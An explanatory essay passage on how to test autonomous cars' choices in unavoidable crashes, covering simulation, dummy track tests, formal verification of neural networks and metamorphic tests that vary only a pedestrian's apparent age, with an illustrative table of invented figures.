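Real crashes are another source of rare scenes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns written descriptions of crashes into simulations. It fills in a template with the vehicles' speeds, the gaps between them, the type of map and a pattern of movement, such as sudden braking. This gives testers many crashes they would not have invented. Simulating a dilemma requires more information, especially about who was standing where the car did not go. Crash descriptions often lack this information, so a tester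 would have to make it up.

A separate problem is how closely a simulated crash resembles a real one. Waymo can generate entirely synthetic camera and lidar readings, and can change the weather, the time of day or the other road users in a recorded scene. But it maintains that no amount of simulation can replace driving with nobody at the wheel, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to judge whether a car is ready. To test a rule on whom to harm, the simulator would have to accurately reproduce the last second before impact, including whether a person freezes or jumps back and when the tyres begin to slide. There appears to be little published evidence on this, and the real recordings that would supply it are rare because such crashes are rare.

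### Track tests with dummies

A track test uses real brakes, tyres and sensors. A tester can pull a dummy out from behind a parked van, measure how long the car takes to detect it, and record the speed at impact. The earlier comparison between braking and steering depended on these quantities.

A tester could also put one dummy ahead of the car and another to the side, too close for the car to avoid both. Showing with 95% confidence that the car follows the rule at least 90% of the time in this one scene would take 29 runs, with the car following the rule in every run. Ten scenes would take 290 runs, each of which might damage a dummy and the car. Testing a million scenes this way would not be feasible.

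Track tests with dummies also leave out much of what makes the choice hard. The dummies move along a set path and do not leap out of the way, and the track has no crowd on the pavement. A dummy has to look enough like a person to the cameras, radar and lidar, and a neural network might still respond to some detail that distinguishes it from a real person. Track tests are therefore best for checking the physical assumptions in a simulation and for confirming that a simple rule, such as braking in lane, works in a few typical scenes.

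### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a property for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. Programmers have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler this way. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which cites both, is about extending such proofs to end-to-end steering in conditions nobody has driven in.

A verifier can check a neural network by following a whole range of inputs through the calculation at once. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. This calculation covers infinitely many pairs of inputs without testing any of them. If the neuron's output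 controlled steering, it would prove that the command never exceeds 1.1 for inputs in these ranges.

The limits become looser from layer to layer. Suppose two neurons both output the same value $x$, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1, and so may fail to prove a true claim. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter limits, but the number of pieces grows quickly in a large network.

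A harder problem is stating what has to be proved. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that networks that receive structured information, such as position and speed, are relatively easy to verify because they usually have only a few layers. Few studies handle camera images directly. An engineer can write "a pedestrian between 10 and 20 metres ahead" as a range of numbers in a list of objects, but no simple range of pixel values contains every picture of a pedestrian and nothing else. Researchers have worked around this with simplified models of the camera or the perception network, mostly for landing aircraft and following lanes.

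An engineer could hope to prove that a planner brakes fully whenever its list of objects leaves no free trajectory. The proof would not show that the list is correct. If Uber's planner had contained such a rule, the proof would have been valid even while the software was wrongly predicting that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane.

### Changing only a person's apparent age

One useful test is to run a simulated crash twice, changing only one person's apparent age, and compare the car's trajectories. This doesn't require a count of dilemmas or agreement about the right answer.

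Software engineers call this metamorphic testing: they check how the output changes when they change the input, because they do not know what the correct output is. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, state the requirement as a formula. Let $p(s)$ be the protected characteristics of the people in a scene $s$, such as age, gender and skin tone, let $r(s)$ be everything else, and let $\pi(s)$ be how the car drives. Then for any two scenes

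$$r(s_i) = r(s_j) \ \text{ and } \ p(s_i) \neq p(s_j) \ \Rightarrow\ \pi(s_i) = \pi(s_j)$$

In practice, the tester would have to do several things to get a result that means anything.

1. Keep the person's height, position and walking speed the same, and change only the face, hair and clothing. A 70-year-old can be as tall as a 30-year-old. A small child cannot, so a test with a child will always mix age with size.
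2. Start both runs from the same state with the same random numbers, so that the simulator adds no difference of its own.
3. Make a control run with a change that should not matter, such as the colour of a jacket. If the car reacts as strongly to the jacket, its reaction to the face is not evidence about age.
4. Allow a small tolerance, because exact equality is too strict for a network that works from images. It should not be too generous, since a shift of 10 centimetres can affect who gets hurt across a fleet.

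Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD. They started the car too fast to stop, for example at 100 km/h, with a woman on the crossing ahead and a girl in the lane to the left. The car tended to hit the girl. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

They do not report running the first scene with the woman and the girl swapped, so its result is hard to interpret. The car may tend to swerve left regardless of who is on each side. These invented figures show how a tester could distinguish that tendency from a choice based on the people.

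| Person ahead | Person on the left | Runs in which the car goes left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 70 |
| Woman | Girl | 85 |
| Girl | Woman | 55 |
| Girl | Girl | 70 |

A tester who ran only the second row would find that the car hit the girl 85 times out of 100 and might conclude that it strongly favours adults. But the other rows show that the car goes left 70 times out of 100 anyway. Age accounts for the other 15, which is still a serious fault. If the car had gone left 85 times in all four rows, age would have played no part.

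A real age effect may also be unintended. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection systems missed children about 20% more often than adults. A car that detects the girl late could hit her more often without giving her a lower weight. To check whether detection is the cause, an engineer can bypass the cameras and give the planner an identical list of objects in both runs. If the difference disappears, it came from detection. The German and EU bans may not cover a difference in detection, but the manufacturer would still want to know about it.

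### Why a prohibition is easier to test than a ranking

Under a prohibition, changing only a person's age should not change the car's trajectory in any scene. The tester doesn't need to know which path was better, how badly anyone would have been injured or even whether the crash was avoidable. One clear violation shows that the car's behaviour depends on age. Passing is weaker evidence because a sample of scenes can miss violations, but each comparison needs only a second simulation, so a tester can run hundreds of thousands.

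A rule that ranks people should change the car's trajectory in some scenes and not in others. Suppose the rule gives a child twice the weight of an adult. If the path towards the child carries a risk of 1% and the path towards the adult 1.5%, the car should steer towards the adult, because the child's risk now counts as 2%. If the adult's risk is 3%, the car should steer towards the child with or without the rule. A tester who replaces the adult with a child and sees no change in the trajectory cannot tell whether the car ignored the rule or applied it correctly, unless the tester has independent estimates of both risks that are better than the car's own.

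Tang and colleagues also propose tests for rankings. One requires the car to hit no more people than are standing in the emptier of two lanes, and another requires it to be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic law than those obeying it. The first is easy to check when the simulator places everyone in full view and both lanes are equally easy to reach, but it becomes ambiguous when reaching the emptier lane requires a swerve that might fail. The second assumes a moral judgment that many people would reject, and a car could fail it because its designers deliberately chose a different one.
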